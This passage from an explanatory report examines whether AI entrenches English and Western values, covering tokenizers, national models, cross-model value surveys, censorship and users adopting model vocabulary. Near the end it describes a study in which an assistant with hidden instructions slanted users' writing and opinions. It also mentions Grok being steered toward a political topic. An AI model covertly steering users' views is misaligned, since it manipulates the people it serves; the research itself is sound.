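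Khanna and Li conclude that English dominates AI because of colonial hierarchies, not technical necessity. Their claim about technical necessity has better support than their claim about colonial hierarchies. Sarvam's newer tokenizer cuts the premium for Odia to 1.43, from 5.01 with GPT-4o's, while needing only about 1% more tokens for English. In Câmara's comparison, DeepSeek's tokenizer uses 16% fewer tokens for Chinese than for English. English has no inherent technical advantage in tokenization. For a language with almost no written text, though, the scarcity is a technical obstacle even if politics caused it.

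The main evidence for the colonial explanation is a map. Khanna and Li find many underrepresented languages in Africa, South Asia and other formerly colonised regions, and many overrepresented ones in Europe. But countries that escaped colonial rule also tend to be richer, with more internet access and longer traditions of schooling in the local language. Khanna and Li didn't compare these explanations, and they acknowledge that data from a single period cannot establish causes.

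Individual cases suggest that the language a state chooses after independence may matter more than whether it was once under foreign rule. The Dutch ruled Java, and after independence Indonesia chose Indonesian, not Javanese, for its schools and offices. Han and colleagues count Indonesian among the better-resourced languages, but not Javanese. They also count Vietnamese and Filipino as better-resourced, although Vietnam and the Philippines were also colonized. Iceland, their example of a privileged language community, was under Danish rule until the twentieth century.

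### Cheap models and default lock-in

*Default Lock-In*, a paper listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, offers an economic explanation. It treats the spread of Western, English-language norms through AI writing tools as an equilibrium, in which neither developers nor customers can save money by choosing differently. Better data and training would not be enough to end it. The paper names three mechanisms that reinforce one another:

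1. Compute concentration: a few countries and companies have most of the computing power needed to build large models, so they build them around their own defaults.
2. Deployment asymmetry: these models are the cheapest option elsewhere too, even where a local model would suit people better.
3. Recursive corpus capture: the models' writing enters the stock of text from which developers train later models.

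Despite the name, this describes entrenchment, not lock-in as defined here, because the paper also proposes ways out, such as publicly controlled computing power. The argument is about Western defaults in general, not those of any one company.

Falling prices weaken the second mechanism. Suppose a business in Lagos would save *d* by using a general Western model, but a local model's better Yoruba would be worth *b* to the business. It chooses the Western model if *d* is larger than *b*. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year (*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*). If both models' prices fell at that rate, *d* would shrink to a thirteenth within a year, while *b* could stay the same.

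The token premium becomes less important for the same reason. At that rate, Hindi would cost in about two months what English costs today, Odia in seven or eight months and Santali in about a year. English would also be cheaper by then, so the ratio would persist, but a premium of several hundred per cent on a very small bill deters few people.

This reply is limited because Epoch AI's estimate covers the cost of a fixed level of performance. Many businesses want the best model available, whose price may fall much less. Lower prices also do little to reduce the concentration of compute, since a country still needs large numbers of chips to train a leading model from scratch.

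In Arimbur and colleagues' example, Sarvam and DeepSeek both cost less than GPT-4o and GPT-5 mini, even in English. Sarvam has had access to computing power subsidised by the Indian government, which may help explain its price. If so, the example supports the remedy in *Default Lock-In*, but it also counts against the claim that Western models always cost least.

### Bad text in small languages

The clearest documented damage to small languages is to their online text. In 2025 MIT Technology Review reported that Kenneth Wehr had taken over the Greenlandic edition of Wikipedia and deleted almost everything in it. Nearly all of its roughly 1,500 articles came from people who did not speak Greenlandic, and many of these people had used machine translation. Wikipedia's language committee later agreed to close the edition. Volunteers on four African-language editions told the magazine that 40%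 to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations.

These articles matter beyond Wikipedia because developers train models on them. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) explains that some contributors meant well but could not judge whether their translations were right. If a language has few other websites, a model may learn a good part of the language from such mistakes, and people may then use that model to write more articles.

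Here bad text is displacing good text, which is different from people giving up a language. Greenlandic is Greenland's official language, and most Greenlanders speak it even though its Wikipedia was poor. Khanna and Li predict that bad models will discourage people from using small languages online and eventually offline, but they have no measurements over time to support this.

People who give up a small language often do so for a national language rather than English. *From Algorithmic Marginalization to AI-Mediated Re-Centering* (2026) considers Hakka, a Chinese language that many families in Taiwan have abandoned for Mandarin. It points out that an AI system can rewrite a Hakka story accurately and still remove its terms for relatives, forms of politeness and oral style. It also considers whether AI designed around Hakka culture could help bring the language back into wider use. There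 is little evidence yet for either outcome. If good models make Mandarin, Hindi and Indonesian more useful, those languages may gain on English while taking speakers from smaller languages, as de Swaan's account of people learning "upward" would suggest.

### Would anyone still need English?

The linguist Nicholas Ostler made the opposite forecast in *The Last Lingua Franca* (2010). He expected English to decline as a lingua franca with no other language to replace it, because machine translation would let people speak and write in their own languages. English replaced French in diplomacy because diplomats still needed a common language, a need Ostler expected to disappear eventually.

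The technology has improved a lot since then. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) tested models by translating text through a series of languages and back, then judging the result. Gemini 3 Flash averaged 93 out of 100 for well-resourced languages and 79 for low-resource ones, where the next-best model scored 64. Caciolai and colleagues note that Meta has released speech recognition for more than 1,600 languages and has built translation on a similar scale. Speakers of many of these languages had no such tools before, though quality probably varies widely among the languages.

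Machine translation can partly replace a common language. *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu, 2019) found that a new translation system on eBay raised exports through the site by 10.9%. Buyers could read listings in their own language instead of relying on some knowledge of English or skipping them.

Church and King's models of language choice imply that translation can discourage people from learning English. Suppose English would let a student talk to 100 more people, and learning it is worth the effort if it adds more than 70 conversation partners. The student would learn it. But if translation provides half the value of each conversation without that effort, learning English adds the equivalent of only 50 partners, and the student no longer has enough reason to learn it. People who already speak English have made the effort and will go on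 using it, so a decline would appear first among schoolchildren.

There is some evidence that translation tools reduce demand for language skills, but it concerns English speakers learning other languages, while Ostler's argument is about other people learning English. The economists Carl Benedikt Frey and Pedro Llanos-Paredes reported in 2025 that in parts of the United States where people used Google Translate more, jobs for translators had grown more slowly and employers had less demand for skills in foreign languages such as Spanish and Chinese. If English speakers give up foreign languages sooner than foreigners give up English, translation could leave English more dominant among people who still learn a second language.

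Demand for English looks strong. The language-learning company Duolingo reported in 2024 that English was the most popular language to study in 135 countries, up from 122 the year before. Many people learn English to get into a university or company that works in it, and they cannot yet meet the entry requirements by using a translation app. Schools also change their curricula slowly. That demand had not fallen by 2026 is therefore weak evidence against a forecast of decline over the coming decades.

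Even if Ostler is right that people will stop needing English, it could continue to influence AI models. A Thai buyer and a Brazilian seller might never exchange a word of English, while the model translating between them relies on concepts shaped mostly by English text. English would then still affect which distinctions survive translation. Without people learning English because others speak it, however, the network effect that favoured it over French would no longer protect it, and developers could reduce its influence by changing the training data.

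### National and regional models

Several governments and companies have built models of varying quality for their own languages, the closest equivalent in AI to the resistance on Phillipson's list. SEA-LION's 27-billion-weight model solved 83.8% of the mathematics problems in the eight less-resourced languages in Han and colleagues' tests. Gemma 3, the Google model it is based on, solved 83.6%. SEA-LION was slightly better than Gemma 3 at answering questions and slightly worse at summarising. The additional training in Southeast Asian languages made little difference on these tests, and Gemini 3.7 Flash was well ahead of both models. Tests translated from English may miss what a regional model does best, such as local history or forms of address.

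Switzerland's Apertus, which public institutions trained from scratch, comes closer to its rivals in other languages than in English. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the 8-billion-weight version scores 13 points below a similar-sized Qwen model on tests of knowledge in English, but only two or three points below it on multilingual and cultural tests. According to *Apertus* (2025), the developers had collected Swiss court rulings, parliamentary debates and texts in Romansh, the smallest national language, but left this material out of the first stage of training to keep it neutral.

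Public budgets for AI are small by the industry's standards. OpenEuroLLM, a project to build open models for the languages of the European Union, began in 2025 with €37.4 million. Sam Altman said in 2023 that training GPT-4 cost more than $100 million. A public project can still afford to adapt or train a modest model, especially as the cost of reaching a given level of performance falls, but it is unlikely to match the leading models on the hardest tasks.

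Little public evidence shows how many people use these models. European models are far behind Chinese ones in Lambert and Brand's download counts, but the European total includes Mistral's commercial models as well as public projects. A model can also run inside a government website or a bank's telephone service, where no traffic-measurement company would count it.

Many national models depend on foreign ones. A developer who starts from someone else's weights saves most of the cost of training but inherits much of what the original model learned. Câmara argues that this includes its knowledge, cultural defaults and often its tokenizer. Sarvam-M, one of Sarvam's earlier models, splits text into tokens exactly as its French base model does, so an Odia message needs nearly 13 times as many tokens as an English one. Sarvam's later 30B and 105B models have their own tokenizer, which lowers that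 ratio to 1.43. *Computational Orientalism* (2026) cites a comparison in which six Indian models came no closer to Indian values than Western models did.

The dependence also extends to data. *Dicta-LM 3.0* (2026) describes Hebrew models, one of which was made by further training an NVIDIA model. English makes up 25% of the additional data, partly to keep the models from losing what they had learned earlier. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model with dedicated Korean data, but about 70% of its training text comes from NVIDIA's public collections, which are mostly English and computer code. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) describes a model trained on a higher share of German, with some of the data also drawn from NVIDIA's datasets. Developers in Israel, South Korea and Germany can control their own weights and still train on English text that one American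 company selected.

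## Do models from different developers express the same values?

Someone who dislikes ChatGPT's advice about a family quarrel can take the problem to Claude, Gemini or DeepSeek. If they all give much the same advice, switching changes little, and one outlook could become entrenched even if developers compete fiercely. Researchers can check for a shared outlook by comparing the models' answers, whether or not the models believe anything.

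### From a survey answer to a point on a map

Many comparisons rely on the World Values Survey, which has asked people around the world about religion, family, work and politics since the 1980s. Researchers ask a model the survey's questions and see which countries' answers are closest to the model's. They often show the result on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map. As *Measuring the Machine* (2026) explains, one axis runs from concern with security and conformity to autonomy and tolerance, and the other from religion and authority to a secular outlook. *Culturally Grounded Personas in Large Language Models* (2026) lists the ten measures behind the map as happiness, trust in other people, respect for authority, signing petitions, the importance of God, national pride, views on homosexuality, views on abortion, an index of priorities and an index of independence.

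Suppose a researcher asks a model how justifiable homosexuality is, from 1 (never) to 10 (always), and the model answers 9. If the average across countries is 4.5, with a standard deviation of 2.2, the answer is (9 − 4.5)/2.2, or 2.05 standard deviations above average. The researcher treats the other nine answers in the same way, then adds up all ten using two sets of weights that best separate the countries. Suppose this gives totals of 1.5 and 0.8. *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment* (2026) gives the formulas that turn such totals into a position on the map:

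x = 1.81 × 1.5 + 0.38 = 3.10

y = 1.61 × 0.8 − 0.01 = 1.28

This imaginary model would be in the tolerant, secular corner of the map, with the Nordic countries. If a small change in wording had changed its answer from 9 to 7, and the question had a weight of 0.4 in the first total, the model would have moved about 0.66 to the left, roughly a tenth of the map's width.

Models' answers depend on wording, though researchers disagree about how much. Barmettler, whose own tests are described below, cites one study in which a model's position on a political test swung with the wording, and another in which the choice of model explained over 90% of the variation in answers and wording under 2%. Comparisons between models are therefore probably more reliable than any one model's position on a map. Some of the ten measures also make little sense for a model, such as happiness, which a model can't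 report in the ordinary way, and signing petitions, which a model has never been asked to do.

Forced choices are another weakness, because a model told to reply only with a number cannot explain, as it might in a conversation, that its answer depends on the circumstances. Anthropic avoided this in *Values in the Wild* (2025) by analysing about 300,000 real conversations in which Claude had to make a value judgement. But the company could study only its own model this way, and users may bring different problems to ChatGPT.

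### Where rival models agree

The most direct comparison of American and Chinese models found little difference between them. In *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked ten models from each country how justifiable 19 actions were, from divorce to terrorism, and compared the answers with those of 2,808 Chinese and 2,357 American respondents to the World Values Survey. They also used a questionnaire about moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity.

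All 20 models that Haslett and colleagues tested answered more like Americans than like Chinese people. The researchers scored similarity on a scale where 1 means that two sets of answers have the same pattern and 0 means that they are unrelated. On the survey questions, the models' similarity to Americans was on average 0.30 higher than their similarity to Chinese people. This gap was only about 0.03 smaller for the Chinese models. Models and Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than Chinese respondents were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without entitlement.

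However, the study compared models with only two countries, so a model that answered like a Swede would probably also count as American. The study shows that Chinese models do not give typical Chinese answers, but it is weaker evidence that their values are specifically American. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) sorts survey respondents from around the world into five broad types and finds that current models most resemble the rarest type, which accounts for 10.5% of people. The models may therefore share an outlook that is unusual in most countries.

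Political questionnaires also show close agreement. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) gave 66 models from the United States, China, France, Canada and Israel 67 policy questions from Smartvote, a Swiss website that matches voters with candidates. All the models were left of the Swiss parliament's centre, and the developer's country had no detectable effect. On average, the leading models of different families agreed with one another slightly more than politicians from the same party (92.3% against 88.6%). However, the study asked the questions only in German and could have missed small national differences.

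This agreement largely disappeared when Barmettler gave leading models official summaries of 48 real Swiss referendums and told them to vote. Most now agreed more with centrist parties than with the left. Grok voted yes on 6% of the proposals, Mistral's model on 17%, GPT-5.4 on 48% and Llama on 65%. Grok and Mistral's model rejected progressive and conservative proposals at similar rates, which suggests a bias against change rather than a political preference. Models can therefore agree on general policies and still make quite different decisions. A charity that used a model to screen proposals might get different decisions after changing supplier, even if both models had given the same answers to a questionnaire.

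### Where they split

Models differ most clearly on politics that a government wants to control. In *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (2026), Pan and Xu asked each of nine models the same 145 questions about Chinese politics 100 times. When they asked in Chinese, BaiChuan refused about 60% of the time, DeepSeek 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 3% of the time. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

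The gap was much smaller on less sensitive topics, so the Chinese models were probably not refusing just because they were less capable. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, came out before China's rules for generative AI services took effect in August 2023. This timing fits the idea that the rules caused the refusals, but Pan and Xu acknowledge that their comparison cannot prove it. The Chinese models they tested date from 2023, except for DeepSeek's.

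Less direct questions reveal a wider range of differences. Without mentioning values, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures. In a separate conversation, they asked each model how positive its description was. American models asked in English were much more positive about Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists than Chinese models asked in Chinese were. Models from Arab countries differed most from the rest and were less positive about people associated with equality and minority rights. Teuken, a German model designed to reflect European values, was an outlier in French and Spanish.

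Models from different American developers also express different values when a request forces them to choose between two good things. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI on more than 300,000 such requests. The models disagreed substantially on more than 70,000 of them. Claude models tended to prioritize ethical responsibility, Gemini models emotional depth, and OpenAI and xAI models efficiency. The researchers designed these requests to expose disagreement, so the models presumably agree more often in everyday use.

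Advice about families may show a difference between American and Chinese models that the survey questions missed. Barkin (2026), in *AI fluency hides a persistent Western bias*, asked ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini about Indonesian concepts. When asked to define *malu*, a feeling of shame tied to one's place among other people, the models mentioned its social side, but when the word came up in a scenario, they treated it as a private emotion to manage through self-reflection and confidence. He reports that Chinese models are more likely to recommend staying silent or speaking indirectly in a workplace disagreement to preserve harmony. Barkin is an anthropologist who has studied Indonesia for 30 years, but his article doesn't report how often each kind of answer appeared.

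### Asking in another language

*Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment* (Wedgwood, Thaker et al., 2026) tests whether a model's answers move closer to local opinion when it is asked in a local language, such as Arabic for Egypt or Spanish for Mexico. The study used 101 survey questions, seven languages and 13 countries. It measured the gap between each model's English answers and local people's answers, then checked how much of the gap closed when the request changed. The table gives the percentage that closed, and a negative number means the model moved further from local opinion.

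| Model | Asked in the local language | Told the user's country | Asked to predict a local person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −1% | 2% | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −3% | 6% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 10% | 20% |
| Qwen3-235B | −11% | −2% | 11% |

Changing the language often changed the answers but rarely brought them closer to local opinion. The models could evidently have matched local opinion better than they did by default, because three of them came much closer when asked to predict it. They improved most consistently on religion, which suggests that their usual answers were far from those of people in religious countries such as Jordan. No model could have matched local opinion exactly, since it gave one answer to each question while people in any country give many.

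Language makes more difference to answers about governments. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked American models the same questions about Chinese politics in English and Chinese. Raters who compared GPT-3.5's answers without knowing which was which found the Chinese answer more favourable to the government 75% of the time. Across 37 other countries, answers in the national language tended to favour the government more where the press was less free. The main tests gave similar results when repeated on newer models.

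Some models are more consistent across languages than others. Barmettler put the referendum questions to models in each of Switzerland's four national languages. The votes were the same in all four languages on 98% of the proposals for GPT-5.4, 94% for Claude and only 50% for Mistral's model. The differences between languages did not match those between French-speaking and German-speaking Swiss voters, so the less consistent models were not adapting to local opinion.

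### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Shared values might also show up in what models write when no answer is right or wrong. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests that people had sent to ChatGPT, such as for stories, slogans or ideas. They selected 100 and had each model answer each one 50 times. They compared the answers using software that represents a text's meaning as a list of numbers and scores how closely two lists match.

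Different models' answers to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82, while answers to unrelated requests scored 0.1 to 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching" when asked to describe a range of iPhone cases. Most models compared time to a river when asked for a metaphor about it.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that answers to unrelated requests are a poor standard of comparison, because any two people describing the same phone case will use some of the same words. When they compared answers that gave different ideas in response to the same request, the typical similarity was already 0.70 to 0.72, so the lower end of Jiang and colleagues' range is not evidence that different models have the same ideas. They did find some similarity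 beyond this. But people might also give similar answers, since they have compared time to a river since antiquity, and nobody had collected human answers to the same requests to check.

The models' answers about time were more uniform than Jiang and colleagues' description suggests. Jiang and colleagues saw two main groups of answers, one about rivers and one about weavers. Schaeffer and colleagues checked answers from 43 of the original models and found rivers in 90% and weaving in 3%. Rivers also appeared in 80% of the answers from 15 newer models. A person who tried several models would therefore probably get a river from nearly all of them, though time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics Schaeffer and colleagues tested.

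Models that use the same metaphors can still hold different values. A Chinese and an American model, for example, could both compare time to a river but disagree about Hong Kong. These results concern models becoming more similar in style and ideas, which could happen even if their developers' politics grew further apart.

### Why models resemble one another

One likely cause is that rival developers train on overlapping web text, much of it in English. An early case suggests that a model can pick up values from such text alone. In *The ghost in the machine speaks with an American accent*, Johnson, Dias Duran and colleagues (2026) report tests from 2021 on a version of GPT-3 that had received little post-training. They asked it to summarise laws, speeches and works of philosophy. It described Australia's firearms policy as a threat to liberty and recast a humanitarian appeal by Angela Merkel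 as a case for immigration control. Its summaries of United Nations documents stayed closer to the originals. That version no longer exists, and developers now use far more post-training, so the tests are mainly of historical interest.

Some developers also train on the output of other companies' models. OpenAI has alleged that DeepSeek did this with its GPT models. If so, DeepSeek's models could have picked up values as well as skills. Haslett and colleagues mention this alleged training as one possible reason for the American pattern in Chinese models, but developers have not released the data needed to check it.

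Post-training may then push models towards the same preferences. Developers have often used online platforms to hire people to judge answers. *Why AI Is WEIRD and Shouldn't Be This Way* (Mihalcea, Ignat and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2018 survey of one such platform, Amazon's Mechanical Turk, which found that 75% of workers were in the United States and 16% in India. The survey is old, and leading developers may no longer rely on the platform. But even developers in different countries could end up with similar models if they all reward helpful and harmless answers. Barmettler thinks post-training is the most likely cause of the models' shared political lean, because earlier research found that models start near the centre and move left during post-training.

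A government can influence rival models through the training text they share. Waight and colleagues found that 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese-language part of a public training collection, closely matched articles that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. The share reached 24% among documents that mentioned some leaders and political institutions. When they trained a small American model on scripted articles, it began to produce text denying that China was an autocracy. Beijing can therefore affect what Claude writes in Chinese without any authority over Anthropic.

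### Law and the developer's rules

National law creates differences between models more directly. China's 2023 rules require generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines national unity. Companies must register public services with the regulator before launching them, and 611 had done so by November 2025, according to CEIAS's *Chinese LLMs and the spillover effects of political alignment*. In the United States, a July 2025 executive order tells federal agencies to buy only models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The order applies to government purchases, but it could also affect models sold to the public, because a company may not want to maintain a separate model for officials.

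Developers can also create differences that the law doesn't require. Waight and colleagues note that xAI admitted a software change had steered Grok towards a particular political topic. Most developers' intentions are less dramatic, and some developers have published theirs. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which it rewrote in January 2026, and OpenAI's Model Spec are the most detailed examples.

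Anthropic and OpenAI want fairly similar behaviour from their models on contested questions. Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information by default, use neutral terms and generally keep its opinions on divisive political issues to itself. OpenAI wants its models to take an objective point of view by default and describe the main positions fairly. Neither company wants a model to present the evidence as balanced when it isn't. A user who moves from ChatGPT to Claude for a more opinionated adviser may therefore be disappointed.

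Anthropic and OpenAI differ more in how they expect a model to reach its answers. Anthropic mostly prefers to cultivate good values and judgement in Claude, with a short list of absolute prohibitions. OpenAI puts more weight on a ranked set of instructions, and says that its models should not pursue an agenda of their own. Anthropic's document explicitly tells Claude to respect people who hold different worldviews and to be wary of making the world more uniform. OpenAI supports pluralism more by letting people discuss almost any topic and ask for any point of view.

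Both companies let users override the default of balance, for example to get a one-sided speech for a debate class. But a user has to notice a default before changing it, and someone who has only seen *malu* treated as a private emotion may not think to ask for another interpretation.

### When everyone relies on the same judgement

Similar models could do harm even if each were better than the human judgement it replaced. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan showed how in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). In their model, firms compete for job candidates and can rank them with their own staff or with an algorithm that all the firms share.

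Suppose two firms each hire one of three candidates, only one of whom is any good. The firms choose in random order. A manager ranks the good candidate first 60% of the time, second 25% and third 15%. An algorithm is more accurate, at 65%, 22% and 13%.

If both firms use managers who make independent mistakes, the first manager to choose misses the good candidate 40% of the time. The second then has a 27.5% chance of preferring the remaining weak candidate, so the good one goes unhired in 11% of cases (0.40 × 0.275). If both firms use the algorithm, they share a ranking, and the good candidate goes unhired whenever the algorithm ranks them third, which happens 13% of the time.

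| Who ranks the candidates | First firm's chance of hiring the good one | Second firm's chance |
|---|---|---|
| Managers at both firms | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Algorithm at the first firm only | 47.7% | 42.7% |
| Algorithm at both firms | 43.5% | 43.5% |

Each firm does better by using the algorithm, whatever the other does, but when both use it, both do worse than when they relied on managers. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that this can happen under fairly general conditions. If the algorithm were much more accurate, however, both firms would gain from using it.

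Models from rival developers don't seem to make independent mistakes, so buying from several developers may not avoid the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of test questions, two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Kleinberg and Raghavan's result concerns mistakes about who is good at a job, and many questions of value have no agreed right answer. But the result still applies when shared values affect hiring decisions, for example if every model undervalues applicants who describe their achievements modestly.

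### Making room for more than one outlook

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen et al., 2024) describes three ways a model could be pluralistic. The model could set out the range of reasonable answers, adopt a particular outlook on request, or give each answer as often as a given population does.

Personalisation is mostly an attempt to match the user's outlook, and so far it works only modestly. Telling a model the user's country closed at most a tenth of the gap with local opinion, as the table of Wedgwood and colleagues' results shows. A closer match is not always better, because an Egyptian who asks for advice may not want the average Egyptian's view. A model's picture of a country may also be out of date. *Accurate in space, unreliable in time* (2026), which tests four models on 40 countries, finds them better at placing a country's values than at tracking how those values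 have changed.

Rewording a request can make answers more varied. When Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write metaphors as a poet known for startling imagery, the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers they could classify. A company could add such an instruction for all its users. But the number of distinct ideas did not clearly rise, and the researchers did not check whether the new metaphors were any good.

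Training can have a more lasting effect. *Reasoning Shapes Alignment* (2025) derives a country's norms from its survey answers and trains a model on them. This brings the model's answers closer to the country's, including on data outside the training set. A developer could make many national versions this way, though each would again present a single outlook to a whole country.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries for *Cultivating Pluralism in Algorithmic Monoculture* and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If the answers that raters compare during post-training all reflect similar values, the raters cannot express a preference for anything else. The researchers therefore had a model write deliberately different answers, and collected almost 200,000 comparisons that other developers can use.

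If this succeeds, one model could offer a wider range of outlooks than several rivals do now. Its users would then depend less on competition for that range and more on the developer, which could narrow it in the next update.

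## Do users take on a model's language and values?

Rival models may offer everyone the same metaphors and much the same advice, but this matters for entrenchment only if people adopt them. Phillipson thought English stayed dominant partly because teachers and learners came to regard it as normal and correct, and nobody then had to enforce that belief.

People who use an AI assistant could change in three ways. Suppose an assistant offers an office worker in Pune the phrase "I hope this email finds you well". She may accept it because it saves typing. She may later write it without the assistant. She may also come to think that her old greeting was wrong. Accepting a suggestion is the easiest change to observe, but she could return to her old greeting once she stops using the assistant. A change in her unaided writing would remain after she stopped using it. A belief that the model's English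 is better than hers would come closest to what Phillipson described.

### Accepting what the model suggests

For *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2024), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans online, each of whom had lived in their own country since birth. Each person wrote at least 50 words in English for each of four tasks: describing their favourite food, celebrity or public figure, and festival, and emailing their boss to ask for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly chose 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to receive suggestions of up to ten words from GPT-4o as they typed. The instructions to the model didn't mention a country. The first food it suggested to Indians was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas.

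Indians relied on the suggestions more. On average, 53% of the text in their essays came from the model, compared with 42% for Americans. Both groups finished about a third faster. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that Americans benefited more, but only because they needed fewer suggestions to save a similar amount of time.

To see whether the essays became more alike, the researchers scored how close they were in meaning. They also trained a program to guess which country a writer came from.

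| Measure | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of Indian and American essays | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, all topics | 90.6% | 83.5% |
| Correct guesses of the writer's country, email only | 82.9% | 60.0% |
| Indians who chose an Indian public figure | 13 of 24 | 16 of 36 |
| Indians who chose Christmas | 3 of 24 | 5 of 36 |
| Indians who chose sushi | 0 of 24 | 3 of 36 |

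The rise in similarity has an effect size (Cohen's *d*) of 0.44. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, and researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. With suggestions, Indians moved further towards unaided American writing (*d* = 0.22) than Americans did towards unaided Indian writing (*d* = 0.12).

Most Indian participants kept their own favourite foods and festivals, so the model changed their writing more than their choices. One person writing unaided about Diwali described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family and lighting earthen lamps. Another, writing with the model's suggestions, mentioned lights, sweets, family gatherings and "happiness and warmth". Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, because a grammar checker found no significant fall in the Indian participants' errors.

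The result is less certain than it looks from the published statistics. The similarity test treated every pair of essays as a separate observation, so 53 people writing without AI supplied 2,784 data points. Indian participants' writing may also have shifted more because they accepted more suggested text. Agarwal and colleagues count that heavier reliance as part of the effect. This is reasonable for a forecast, since people would presumably rely on suggestions outside an experiment too. But nobody in the study wrote again without the model, so the study shows only which suggestions people accept.

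Writers can feel in control even as a model influences what they write. *Reactive Writers* (2026) drew on 19 interviews and 1,291 writing sessions with an assistant whose suggestions expressed particular opinions. It found that people accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they were choosing from ideas the assistant offered.

Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found that students allowed to use AI wrote essays no more similar to one another than students forbidden to use it. They gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write about 500 words on it. A randomly chosen group could use AI however they liked, and a detector flagged 22 percentage points more of that group's text as AI-generated. Most of the group asked ChatGPT to explain things, while only 29% had it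 draft text. Writing suggestions that appear after every pause probably influence wording more than a chatbot that students consult when they are stuck.

### From the screen into speech

Unscripted speech is better evidence than writing that people have adopted ChatGPT's vocabulary, because written text may be pasted from ChatGPT. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024) therefore searched 824,634 mostly spontaneous podcast episodes for words that ChatGPT favours. They compared each word with a mixture of other words that ChatGPT neither favours nor avoids, and whose use had followed the same course before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They used any gap that opened after the release to estimate ChatGPT's effect.

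Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, use of "delve" was about 44% above the comparison level in science and technology podcasts and about 30% above it in business and education podcasts. In sports podcasts it was slightly below. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them clearly so.

Use of "delve" began to fall around mid-2024, when people were learning to recognise the word as a sign of AI and OpenAI was replacing the model that had used it so often. By the last six months of the data, which run to April 2026, it had fallen 15% below its comparison in science and technology podcasts and 35% below in a sample covering all subjects. "Boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" attracted less mockery and have kept their gains.

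A smaller study, *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (Anderson, Galpin and Juzek, 2025), found a similar rise in 22 million words of conversation from 17 podcasts, recorded before and after 2022. Twenty AI-associated words rose by about 23% on average, while their synonyms rose by about 3%, which could be chance. Six of the twenty fell, including "crucial" and "realm". Part of the rise may come from a change in the sample, because Lex Fridman's podcast supplied 21% of the words in the earlier period and 31% in the later one. Anderson and colleagues leave open whether AI caused the change.

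Podcasts can't show whether a speaker picked up a word from a chatbot or from a colleague who uses one. Yakura and colleagues tested direct influence in an experiment with 496 native English speakers, who played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The researchers randomly chose which of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup", the chatbot used for each thing. When players described the pictures aloud, they used the chatbot's word 61% of the time and the alternative 17% of the time. After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, they described new pictures with no chatbot present, and used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 15 players noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

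In a single conversation, people pick up words from a chatbot about as much as they do from one another. If a chatbot leads someone to say "mug", an evening with family who say "cup" could presumably undo the effect. But hundreds of millions of people talk with the same model, far more than talk with any one person. Choosing "mug" over "cup" doesn't involve values, however.

### Opinions after writing with a slanted assistant

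Opinions can shift too, at least when someone has deliberately slanted the assistant. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), 1,506 Americans each wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help, while the others received suggestions from GPT-3, which had hidden instructions to either praise or criticise social media. People with an assistant were about twice as likely as the control group to argue for the position it was instructed to take (*d* = 0.5).

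Participants then answered a survey without the assistant. Among those whose assistant had praised social media, 45% said it was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group. The effect on these answers was about 0.2 in either direction, less than half the effect on the posts. Much of what people wrote with the assistant therefore did not carry over into the beliefs they reported a few minutes later.

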